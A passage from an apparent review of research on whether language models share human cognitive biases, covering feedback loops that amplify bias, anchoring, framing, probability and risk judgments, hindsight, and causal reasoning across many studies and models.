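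Whether a language model repeats an error depends more on how common the error is in the relevant text than on how many people believe it. A popular mistake about medicine may be uncommon in medical writing. Specialist writing offers less protection against biases that specialists share, such as the framing effect, which Tversky and Kahneman also found among physicians.

### How a slight bias can grow

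In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured what happens when a program learns from judgments that are very noisy and slightly biased. Fifty people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second each, and decided whether the faces in each group were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. Only 63% of their answers were correct. Much of the bias came from inexperience, since people chose "sad" 57% of the time in the first block of trials and 52% after that.

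Glickman and Sharot then trained an image classifier on all 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. Half of the groups were more sad than happy, but the classifier chose "sad" 65% of the time, a bias of 15 percentage points, up from 3 in the human answers.

They suspected that noise in the training labels was responsible, so they trained the same classifier on other labels for comparison. Bias in the table is the number of percentage points by which the share of "sad" answers exceeds 50%.

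| Training labels | Bias in the labels | Bias of the classifier | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0 | 1 | 96% |
| Correct labels with 3% switched | 3 | 3 | 94% |
| People's answers | 3 | 15 | 66% |
| Random labels, 53% "sad" | 3 | 50 | 50% |

When the labels were random, the classifier chose "sad" every time. The faces gave no clue to the label, so the best strategy was to always pick the more common one. This matches 53% of the labels, whereas answering "sad" at random 53% of the time matches only about 50%.

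This resembles sampling at a temperature near zero. Suppose that 30% of the groups of faces are too close to call, and that people choose "sad" for 60% of these. If they split the remaining groups equally, they will choose "sad" 53% of the time overall. A classifier that follows the majority will choose "sad" for every doubtful group, which raises its overall rate to 65%. In this invented example, a bias of 3 points becomes one of 15 without any new source of error. A program that sampled its answers from accurate probabilities would still choose "sad" about 53% of the time.

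The classifier was also slightly more accurate than the people who trained it, at 66% against 63%, but with only 300 test cases that difference could easily be due to chance. Still, a program can lose enough noise to match or exceed the accuracy of the people who trained it while becoming much more biased than they are, and a check of overall accuracy would not reveal the added bias.

The bias then spread back to people. Another 50 participants judged 150 groups of faces alone and showed no overall bias. They then judged 300 more, and after each answer they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the classifier disagreed. The share of "sad" responses among their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's, also rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last.

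People did not amplify the bias in the same way. Participants who had studied other people's answers chose "sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the original group. When another 50 people saw these participants' answers instead of the classifier's, their own judgments hardly changed.

The classifier influenced participants partly because it was labelled as an AI. Participants who thought its answers came from another person shifted less, answering "sad" 55% of the time in the last block. Those who saw human answers but thought they came from an AI also reached 55%.

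Glickman and Sharot found a similar influence with the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. After seeing such pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. Unlike the experiment with faces, this one does not show how the generator acquired its bias.

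A further experiment separated the effects of bias and noise. 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, working alone and with three simple programs. One program was always correct, another overestimated the percentage by about 25 points on average, and a third made random errors in both directions. The biased and noisy programs had equally large absolute errors. Participants' own estimates were 0.6 points too high when they worked alone, 2.7 points too high with the biased program, and 1.2 points too high with the noisy one, which was not significantly different from working alone. Participants thought that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured effects were equally large.

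## Anchoring and framing in language models

In most anchoring experiments, an irrelevant number shifts models' answers in the same direction as people's. It is less clear whether the shift is equally large, because researchers have rarely asked people and models identical questions. Experiments on framing have produced conflicting results, and part of the disagreement may come from a plus sign that should be a minus.

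### Four possible results

Asking only whether a model has a bias hides differences that matter for the argument about inheritance. The table shows four results a model could produce on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The first row gives the students' real choices, and the others are invented.

| | Chose the certain programme, lives saved | Chose the certain programme, lives lost | Framing effect |
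|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Human-like | 70% | 25% | 45 points |
| Absent | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Reversed | 30% | 65% | −35 points |
| Larger than in people | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

If models inherit bias from people, they should show a framing effect like the human one. The effect could also be larger than in people, because a model that has copied people's probabilities exaggerates the majority's preference when it samples at a low temperature. A model with the reverse effect, which gambles when outcomes are described as lives saved and plays safe when they are described as deaths, is still biased because the wording shouldn't matter, but it can't have acquired that bias by copying people's choices.

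A model with no framing effect is consistent, but it can still choose badly. A model that always chose the certain programme, even when the gamble would save more lives on average, would have no framing effect.

The same four results are possible for anchoring. Jhang (described in the next section) found anchoring indices near 0 in two frontier models and about 0.95 in a model with 8 billion parameters. The index for people in the wheel-of-fortune experiment was 0.36.

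### Six biases in seven models

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, measured the direction of six biases in seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Besides anchoring and framing, the six were:

- loss aversion, giving losses more weight than equal gains
- confirmation bias, discounting evidence against a view one already holds
- escalation of commitment, sticking with one's own failing decision
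- availability, judging an event more likely because an example comes easily to mind

The questions came from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025). Each question describes a manager's decision and has two versions, a control and a treatment that adds text meant to trigger the bias. Kraishan selected five questions for each bias and gave every model both versions ten times at temperature 1, under several limits on how long the model could reason before answering. With some additional tests, this took 12,350 requests.

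The models answered by choosing from 7 or 11 numbered options, and Kraishan scored each question as follows:

score = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) ÷ (number of options − 1)

The factor k is either 1 or −1. Its purpose is to make the score positive whenever the answers shift the way people's do.

In the anchoring questions, the manager decides what share of a resource to devote to some purpose, in steps of 10%. The treatment begins with a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than a certain percentage, such as 87%. The average anchoring score was 0.163, a shift of about 16 percentage points on this scale.

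The table gives Kraishan's average for each bias alongside the average Malberg and colleagues found when they ran their full benchmark on 20 earlier models. The p-values are Kraishan's, adjusted for six tests.

| Bias | Kraishan, 7 models | p-value | Malberg and colleagues, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.037 | +0.39 |
| Framing | −0.336 | 0.010 | +0.41 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | 0.256 | +0.33 |
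| Confirmation | −0.139 | 0.227 | +0.15 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | 0.197 | +0.07 |
| Availability | −0.035 | 0.256 | +0.11 |

Kraishan concludes that anchoring is the only one of the six biases that runs in the human direction, and that framing is reliably reversed. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation also ran opposite to the human direction in all seven models, but not significantly. Availability was close to zero, with one model differing in direction from the other six.

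The main limitation is that each bias was measured with five questions. Thousands of repetitions show precisely how models answer those questions, but not how they would answer others. Loss aversion has the largest average in Kraishan's column, but it isn't statistically significant because the size of the bias varied so much across the five questions.

### What the framing questions compare

In this benchmark's framing questions, the model rates a performance figure on a seven-point scale. Unlike the disease problem, these questions involve no gamble. The control states the figure positively, as in "90% of deliveries arrived on time", and the treatment states it negatively, as in "10% of deliveries arrived late". Psychologists call this attribute framing, and people usually give the negative version a lower rating. Malberg and colleagues took the design from an earlier experiment on how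 managers judge performance figures.

This makes a reversed effect surprising. A reversal in the disease problem could reflect an unusual attitude to risk, and Kraishan discusses the result in terms of risk preferences. But in these questions, it would mean that models rate a delivery service more highly when the question mentions its late deliveries.

The formulas suggest another explanation. In its usual form, the original benchmark's score is:

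score = k × (control answer − treatment answer) ÷ (larger of the two answers)

The original score subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, and Kraishan's formula reverses the order. Suppose a model rates the service 6 when it reads about punctual deliveries and 4 when it reads about late ones, as a person might. With k equal to 1, the original score is (6 − 4) ÷ 6, or +0.33, and Kraishan's formula gives (4 − 6) ÷ 6, or −0.33.

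Kraishan writes that the study applied the benchmark's k "as specified". Unless the analysis also reversed k to suit the new formula, a human-like framing effect would have appeared reversed.

The other rows of the table fit this explanation. For every bias except anchoring, the two averages have opposite signs, and for framing, confirmation bias and escalation they are also similar in size. (The sizes are only roughly comparable, because the formulas divide by different numbers.)

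Anchoring could be an exception. Malberg and colleagues also have a longer formula that compares how far each answer is from a reference value. If the reference value for anchoring is the anchor itself, a shift toward a high anchor would count as positive under both formulas.

Kraishan explains the disagreement with the earlier results differently. The seven models are newer, and the study averaged ten answers at temperature 1, while Malberg and colleagues took single answers at temperature 0. Heavier post-training might also have pushed models past neutrality. But any of these would have had to reverse five different biases at once. An uncorrected sign is a simpler explanation, though the published formulas aren't enough to prove it. Kraishan has released the scored data and the analysis code, so other researchers can check.

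Until someone does, the reversed framing effect is weak evidence against inheritance. If the sign is wrong, all 27 models in the two studies show framing in the human direction. In the original results, the averages ranged from 0.10 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest in its family. Llama 3.2 1B is a very small model and often failed to choose any option.

Malberg and colleagues gave their questions only to models, and took the direction of each human bias from earlier research that used different questions. Their results therefore don't show whether a score of 0.41 is smaller than people's, about the same, or larger.

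### Other tests of framing

*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers 45 models and eight biases, including framing, with over 2.8 million answers to multiple-choice questions. The models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often an unbiased model would choose the same answers. If a question offered one biased and one unbiased answer, a model choosing at random would pick the biased one half the time.

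The framing of a question can also affect "judges", language models that grade other models' answers. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) describes testing a judge with two opposite questions about the same text, such as whether it seems fine and whether it seems problematic.

A consistent judge that calls 60% of a set of texts fine should call the other 40% problematic. If it calls 55% problematic instead, the two figures add up to 115%, so it must have said yes to both questions for at least 15% of the texts. A general tendency to say yes would produce this pattern without any sensitivity to gains and losses, so we couldn't infer from it how the same model would answer the disease problem.

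The closest comparisons between models and people concern emotional tone. When someone rewords a text positively or negatively, people's and models' ratings of its sentiment tend to shift together. This is human-like behaviour, but it isn't clearly a mistake, because rewording a text can change its sentiment. By contrast, if 200 of 600 people survive, describing the outcome as 400 deaths doesn't change how many live.

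A model could react like a person to emotional wording, contradict itself when a question is turned around, and still choose consistently between two medical programmes. Researchers therefore need to test each kind of framing separately.

### Anchoring in negotiations and in probabilities

Anchoring has produced more consistent results, although researchers disagree about which models resist it. In the original benchmark, 19 of the 20 models had positive anchoring scores. More capable models were not generally more resistant. For example, GPT-4o scored 0.60, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.35. Lou and Sun (2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and also found that anchoring persists in stronger models.

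Other experiments found less anchoring in reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Huang and colleagues (2025) found this using a set of questions called SynAnchors. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found some support for it in simulated price negotiations.

In these negotiations, one model played the seller and another the buyer, and each had a target price. The products and prices came from a collection of bargaining dialogues based on online classified ads. The seller had no special instructions in the baseline condition, but in the anchoring condition it was instructed to open with a price above its target. A third condition kept that instruction and also warned the buyer about the tactic. Takenami and colleagues ran 322 negotiations in each condition.

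On the scale for the buyer's outcome, 1 means paying the buyer's target price and 0 means paying the highest price the buyer should accept. The table shows how far the buyer's outcome fell below the baseline when the seller opened with a high price.

| Buyer | Fall without a warning | Fall with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
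| QwQ (reasoning model) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

In one apartment negotiation, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550. At those prices, a fall of 0.41 means the buyer pays about $290 more, and a fall of 0.26 means about $190 more.

QwQ, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5, lost significantly less than Qwen2.5 with or without a warning. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o only with a warning. Without one, the two models lost about the same amount to a high opening price. The result for reasoning models is therefore less general than the paper's abstract suggests.

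It is also unclear how much of this is anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. Their anchor came from a wheel of fortune and had no bearing on the question about the United Nations. An opening price is evidence of what the seller hopes to get, so a buyer who offers more after seeing a high price may be drawing a reasonable conclusion. The instruction could also have made the seller bargain harder throughout, which would raise the final price even if the opening number had no effect.

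*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) stays closer to the original experiment. One prompt repeats the wheel-of-fortune question about the United Nations, with the same anchors of 10 and 65. Other prompts use different groups of countries or different pairs of anchors, always 55 points apart.

For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that the model would continue with "0%", "1%" and so on up to "100%", rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, and used them to compute an average answer instead of sampling answers. The difference between the averages after the high and the low anchor measures the effect. In most cases the average moved toward the anchor, but the size of the shift varied greatly between models.

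Since this calculation involves no random draw, the shift counts as bias rather than noise.

All six models, from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, were small and old by current standards. A shift in such models could come from simple copying. Language models often repeat words from the prompt, so reading "65" may just make "65%" a more likely continuation. A person anchored by 65 tends to give a higher estimate than they otherwise would, such as 45, without repeating the number. The models' output probabilities could distinguish the two cases, because copying would raise only the anchor's probability, while human-like anchoring would also raise the probabilities of other high numbers.

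Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the prompt in every combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to the probabilities. The anchor's contribution did not always change in the same direction as the average answer, so Valencia-Clavijo does not treat the results as evidence that models and people anchor for the same reasons.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement may arise partly because models have memorized the answers to some questions. African countries make up about 28% of the members of the United Nations, and a model that has memorized this does not need to estimate. Suppose a model recalls the right answer to 80% of the questions in a test and has an anchoring index of 0.36 on the rest, the same as the people who watched the wheel of fortune. Its average index would be about 0.07, so it would look almost immune to anchoring even though it anchors as much as people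 do when it has to estimate.

The benchmark's anchoring questions have no correct answer to recall, because the manager can allocate any share of the budget. This may be why strong models still showed anchoring on them. To compare models of different ability, researchers could use questions that none of the models can answer from memory, or first check which answers each model knows.

A plausible anchor makes bias harder to identify because it may carry information. A model asked "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" may infer that someone considers 87% sensible and adjust its answer. An advisor who did the same would not necessarily be making a mistake. An obviously random number gives a cleaner test of bias, but modern models may also recognise it as part of a famous experiment. Valencia-Clavijo excluded the original question from the overall results because the models could have been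 trained on text about it.

It is also harder to make anchors equally plausible for people and models than for different questions. Jacowitz and Kahneman placed their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of people's unanchored estimates. If a model's unanchored estimates hardly vary, both of those anchors may lie far outside its range, while anchors at the same percentiles of the model's estimates would be almost the same number. A difference in how much people's and models' estimates vary can therefore be mistaken for a difference in how strongly anchors bias them.

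The measured size of an anchoring effect depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model can answer only 30% or 40%, and an anchor raises its probability of choosing 40% from 0.40 to 0.55. At temperature 1, its average answer rises by 1.5 points, from 34% to 35.5%. At temperature 0, where it always chooses the more likely option, its answer rises by 10 points, from 30% to 40%. A larger shift in probability, from 0.10 to 0.40, would raise the average answer at temperature 1 by 3 points but leave the answer at temperature 0 unchanged at 30%.

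The formulas also differ. The usual benchmark score divides by the larger answer, so a move from option 2 to option 1 counts as 0.5, while a move from option 10 to option 9 counts as 0.1. Kraishan's formula treats both moves equally. A negotiated price, a choice among 11 options and an average over 101 probabilities can't be placed on a single scale of susceptibility, even if all three shift toward the anchor.

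### Longer reasoning

A popular theory in psychology holds that biases such as anchoring come from fast, intuitive thinking and that slower deliberation can correct them. If the text that a reasoning model writes before answering works like deliberation, writing more of it should reduce bias. Kraishan designed the experiment mainly to test this prediction.

The study compared each family's reasoning model with a version that answers directly. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, that version was the same model with reasoning switched off. For the other two families, it was a closely related model, so differences in training could also affect the comparison.

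In every family, the reasoning model's biases were slightly larger in absolute value. The average difference was 0.031 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074), so it could easily be due to chance. The possible sign error doesn't affect this comparison of absolute values.

Kraishan also varied the maximum length of the reasoning, from 0 to 8,192 tokens, and recorded how much the models actually wrote. The limits had little effect:

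| Model | Average reasoning tokens when reasoning was on |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 to 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 to 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 to 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 to 1,440 |

No model became reliably less biased as it wrote more. But only Claude's reasoning varied much in length when the limit changed, and it stayed well below the higher limits. GPT-5.1's reasoning was about equally short at every setting. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning did not reduce bias on these questions, but it does not show what would happen if a model worked on a question for an hour.

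Ignoring the sign of the scores makes noise look like bias. Malberg and colleagues included a program that chose its answers at random. Its average score was zero, as it should be, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than any language model's (0.30 to 0.40).

Kraishan reduced this problem by averaging ten answers to each version of a question. But if a treatment had no effect and a model's answers on the 11-option scale had a standard deviation of one option, chance differences between the two sets of ten answers would still produce an average absolute score of about 0.036, slightly more than the whole difference between the reasoning models and the others. Reasoning could have reduced a small bias while making the answers noisier, or the reverse, and this measure might not show it.

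Anchoring did seem to weaken when Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell on all five questions, but the average fall was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Kraishan's results don't necessarily contradict those of Takenami and colleagues. A model acting as a buyer in a negotiation has a target price to return to, and can use its reasoning to plan a counteroffer. When the model acts as a manager who may allocate any share of a budget, it has no such standard, so it can reason at length and still find no grounds to reject the number it was given.

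In the negotiations, o1 without a warning lost as much to a high opening price as GPT-4o did, even though Takenami and colleagues had set its reasoning effort to "high". With a warning, o1's loss fell by half, while GPT-4o's fell by only about a sixth. Here too, the extra reasoning seems to have helped o1 mainly when it had a warning about what to resist.

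## Errors of probability, risk and moral choice in language models

Someone who thinks that a coin is due to land tails after five heads in a row has a mistaken belief about probability. Someone who turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 may dislike losing money, and a preference like that may not be an error.

Economists judge beliefs and preferences by different standards. Beliefs should follow the rules of probability, including Bayes' rule, which determines how much new evidence should change an estimate. Preferences should follow expected utility theory, in which a person gives each possible final outcome a value and picks the option with the highest value on average. People can value outcomes however they like, so a cautious person and a bold one can both satisfy the theory, but certain inconsistent choices violate it.

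The difference matters for the argument that models inherit human biases, because a model can learn the correction to a common mistake about probability from its training text, but the text contains no correction for a taste that most people share.

### Sixteen questions for twelve models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. Most of the questions came from classic experiments on people. Each model answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. Bini and colleagues called an answer rational if it followed expected utility theory and the rules of probability, human-like if it was irrational in the way most people are, and "other" if it was neither.

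One of the preference questions resembles the disease problem, but with money. In the first scenario, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both scenarios offer a choice between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain gain in the first and gamble in the second.

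The table shows how often the largest recent model in each family gave the human-like answer to the preference questions.

| Pattern | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing safe with gains but gambling with losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Misjudging the importance of small probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
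| Considering one decision in isolation | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Impatience about the near future only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

On the belief questions, the same models were mostly rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mainly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. All four always avoided the gambler's fallacy (the mistake about the coin) and the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

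These belief questions are famous, so the models may have memorized the answers. But textbooks cover the preference questions too, so memorization alone doesn't explain why the models did so much better on the belief questions.

The "rational" label also excludes some choices that the theory allows. In the money question, a model that gambled in both scenarios would be consistent and would give up no money on average, since both options have the same expected value. Bini and colleagues counted a model as rational only if it chose the certain amount in both scenarios, and they put the consistent gambler under "other".

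As in the disease problem, a temperature below 1 exaggerates whichever answer the model already favours, so a figure of 100% doesn't mean that the model's tendency is stronger than people's.

### Do larger and newer models become more human-like?

Bini and colleagues compared each family's largest recent model with an older one and with a smaller one of the same generation. The differences, in percentage points, were:

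| Comparison | Rational, preferences | Human-like, preferences | Rational, beliefs | Human-like, beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer minus older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger minus smaller | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 22-point rise in human-like preferences in larger models. Larger models were clearly less rational about preferences, but the evidence that they were more human-like is weaker because some of their answers fell under "other".

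The improvement on beliefs is better supported because it rests on ten questions rather than six. The comparisons also mix several changes. Claude 3 Opus is about five times as large as the older Claude 2, according to unofficial estimates listed by Bini and colleagues, so the comparison between generations is partly a comparison of size. They also treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although its size is unknown and it scores slightly higher on a general knowledge test.

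A forecasting task supports the result for beliefs. The models received a chart of 40 past values of a random quantity and predicted the next ones. Each value was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock, and people tend to overestimate that fraction. If the fraction is 0.2 and the latest value is 20, the best forecast is 4, but someone who thinks the fraction is 0.6 will predict 12. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made roughly correct forecasts one step ahead, while the smaller models overestimated the fraction as people do. The large models also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead.

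An investment task supports the result for preferences less well than Bini and colleagues suggest. People invest more in a stock when the eye-catching parts of its price chart show good returns. Bini and colleagues report that larger models' investments depended more on this than smaller models' did. But the smaller models invested less in such stocks, and the increase in GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro was too small to reverse that. On both of the study's measures, only Claude 3 Opus showed the human tendency, and on one of them only barely.

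In *The Bias is in the Details*, larger Qwen2.5 models were less cautious than smaller ones, or at least no more so, which is evidence against the trend for preferences. One of the eight biases it covers, labelled "prospect theory bias", concerns choices such as a certain 100 coins or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and the study counts taking the certain 100 as bias. The smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) gave the biased answer to 59% of such questions, compared with 38% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

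The two results are compatible if larger models are better at calculating averages. The averages favour the gamble in the coin question but are equal for both options in the money question, so a model that calculates them may still give the usual human answer to the money question. If so, models' answers to questions about risk should be less human-like when one option is clearly worth more.

### Loss aversion

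Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly loss-averse answers, whereas Kraishan's seven newer models leaned against loss aversion on average. The possible sign error in Kraishan's scores would remove the conflict. Even if the sign is right, the two results could both hold, because loss aversion seems to depend heavily on the model and the question. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B never gave the loss-averse answer to the question that Bini and colleagues asked, and Kraishan's results varied widely between questions. One question in one study and five in another are too few to establish a general tendency in either direction. (Whether loss aversion is an error at all is a separate dispute.)

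Instructions had mixed effects on the models' answers. Telling the models to think as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers by only 4 percentage points on preferences and 3 on beliefs. For three questions about risk, including the one on loss aversion, Bini and colleagues then added a summary of the biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found, and told the models to avoid them. The share of rational answers fell by 29 points, and the share of human-like answers rose by about 20. The summary may have encouraged the usual human answers more than the instruction discouraged them.

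### Probability judgments in the models of late 2026

The models that Bini and colleagues tested are now old. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning levels. Jhang also tested two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, for comparison. Many of the questions were written for the study, so the models are less likely to have seen them before.

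The base-rate questions describe a test for some condition. Suppose the test detects 90% of real cases but gives a positive result for 10% of people without the condition. If 1% of people have it, then out of 10,000 people the test will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 990. The chance that someone with a positive result has the condition is therefore 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. People often neglect the base rate of 1% and give a much higher answer.

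Jhang varied the base rate between 1%, 10% and 30% and measured how much the answers changed with it, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the base rate and 1 is correct. All six configurations scored between 1.000 and 1.002. Their answers were off by less than 0.03 percentage points on average, so even the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered these questions almost perfectly.

That success depended on how the questions presented the numbers. In a follow-up with only four problems, Jhang embedded similar information in stories, and Qwen3-8B's average error rose to about 30 percentage points. Jhang didn't give these problems to the frontier models. Still, the result suggests that Qwen3-8B could apply Bayes' rule when the question laid out the inputs, but often failed to recognise when to apply it.

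Jhang's anchoring questions also show small errors in strong models. The models were told that the anchors, which were one and a half times the true answer and two-thirds of it, came from a random number generator. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had anchoring indices near 0. Their indices rose to 0.43 and 0.49 when they were told that the same numbers came from a reliable source, so they were distinguishing useful numbers from useless ones. Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 2.23.

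Memory probably explains some of the difference between models. In a preliminary round without anchors, Jhang checked for answers that each model already knew, and the rate was 80% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 70% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 15% for Qwen3-8B.

### Conjunction errors and noise

To test for the conjunction fallacy, Jhang wrote 20 short descriptions of people in the style of Tversky and Kahneman. One describes a keen birdwatcher, and the question is how likely he is to both drive a lorry for a living and belong to a birdwatching club. He can't be more likely to do both than to drive a lorry.

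When Jhang asked about the two statements separately, the frontier models' average estimate for the pair was about the same as for the single statement, or lower. Qwen3-8B rated the pair 13 points higher than the single statement on average, and gpt-oss-120b rated it 10 points higher. Both errors disappeared from the averages when the models gave all their estimates in a single answer, where they could compare them.

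Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared GPT-5 directly with people and, according to Jhang, found conjunction errors in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% of people's.

A difference in error rates between GPT-5 and people doesn't show whether GPT-5 has less bias or less noise. Suppose a person's estimates average 30% for one event and 25% for that event together with another, which is the right order. If each estimate varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the second will exceed the first, a conjunction error, about 36% of the time. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, this will happen about 4% of the time. A model could therefore make far fewer conjunction errors than people because its answers vary less.

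Symmetrical noise like this can't push the error rate above 50% if the average estimates are in the right order. The human error rate was 58.5%, which suggests that people also shared a bias on at least some questions. To find out how much of GPT-5's advantage comes from differences in noise and how much from differences in bias, researchers would need to compare average estimates as well as count errors.

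### Hindsight and the status quo

People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. Jhang tested language models for this hindsight bias with 90 everyday situations. The models first estimated how likely an outcome was. In separate requests, Jhang told them that the outcome had happened and asked how likely it would have seemed from the situation alone. Only some of these requests included an instruction to set the outcome aside.

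| Model | Shift when told to ignore the outcome | Shift without that instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 points | +46.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 points | +0.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −1.9 points | +9.0 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −4.0 points | −3.1 points |

With the instruction, all four shifts were in the opposite direction to the human bias. They were small, and the planned tests were designed to detect only shifts in the human direction, so the reversal is exploratory. The models may have overcorrected for an outcome they had been told to ignore.

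Without the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates rose by 46 points. The model may have taken the question to mean "How likely is this, given what you now know?", in which case a high answer would be correct. If it instead understood the question as asking about the past, the rise would be an enormous hindsight bias. The result mainly shows how much a small change in wording can affect the estimates.

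Status quo bias, the tendency to keep whatever option is already in place, is usually a pattern in what people prefer. Jhang tested models' beliefs instead, asking them to estimate, for each of 32 everyday decisions, the probability that one of two options was better for the person involved. In some versions of the question, a random process had made that option the person's current one, and switching was free.

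This label changed the frontier models' estimates by less than 1 point on average, and no test confirmed a status quo effect. Advice from someone who had looked into the person's circumstances changed the estimates by 50 to 72 points. The models were right to ignore a random label and reasonable to follow informed advice. But a person can know that the current option is no better and still want to keep it, so these estimates don't show what the models would choose.

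### Causes that compete to explain an effect

Models also avoid some typical human errors about causes. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler can each wet the grass, and that each does so on 30% of days, independently of the other. If the grass is wet, the chance that the sprinkler was on is about 59%. If we then learn that it rained, that chance should fall back to 30%, because the rain already accounts for the wet grass. This is called explaining away, and people usually do too little of it.

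They also tend to treat the presence of one cause as evidence for the other when given no information about the effect. In this example, they would rate the sprinkler as more likely to be on when it is raining, although the two are independent.

*Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* compares more than 20 models with people on 11 tasks of this kind and finds that most models made neither error. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), which appears to describe an earlier version of the same work, reports explaining-away scores of about 0.1 for people and much higher for most models. A minority of models treated independent causes as related. This error became more common when the researchers added irrelevant text to the question, but was still less common than in people.

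The human answers may not be entirely mistaken. People in the study seemed to allow for causes that the question hadn't mentioned, whereas most models applied the stated rules more strictly. Allowing for unknown causes is often sensible in real life. A model that ignores them will do well on a self-contained problem, but might be overconfident about a real one.

### What a bias rate means without people to compare

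In *The Bias is in the Details*, OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest average rate of biased answers, 17.8%, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model had the highest, 57.3%. The study's main results include no human answers to the same questions, so they can't show whether either model is more biased than people. For example, a model that chooses a guaranteed 100 coins over a gamble 37% of the time takes more risks than people if 70% of them would choose the coins, but fewer if only 20% would.

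Each average also combines errors with preferences. In one example, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. Picking the second is a mistake if the patient wants to survive, because the first has a success rate of 89%. But taking the certain coins may be a reasonable choice for someone who can't afford to lose 50. In a third example, the possible answers are that laughter in a room is a good sign, a bad sign or neither, and both "good" and "bad" count as biased.

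Answers that the researchers classed as unrelated to the options don't count as biased either. A weak model that often fails to answer can therefore look less biased than it would if it had to choose an option.

### Condemning someone else's reasoning

Moral judgments often have no agreed right answer, but researchers can check whether a model applies the same standard to itself and to others. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way, repeating an experiment that Cao and colleagues ran on people in 2019.

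In the first part, a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the pilot, then was told that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control. Both models initially rated the man as more likely to be the pilot, and both revised their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

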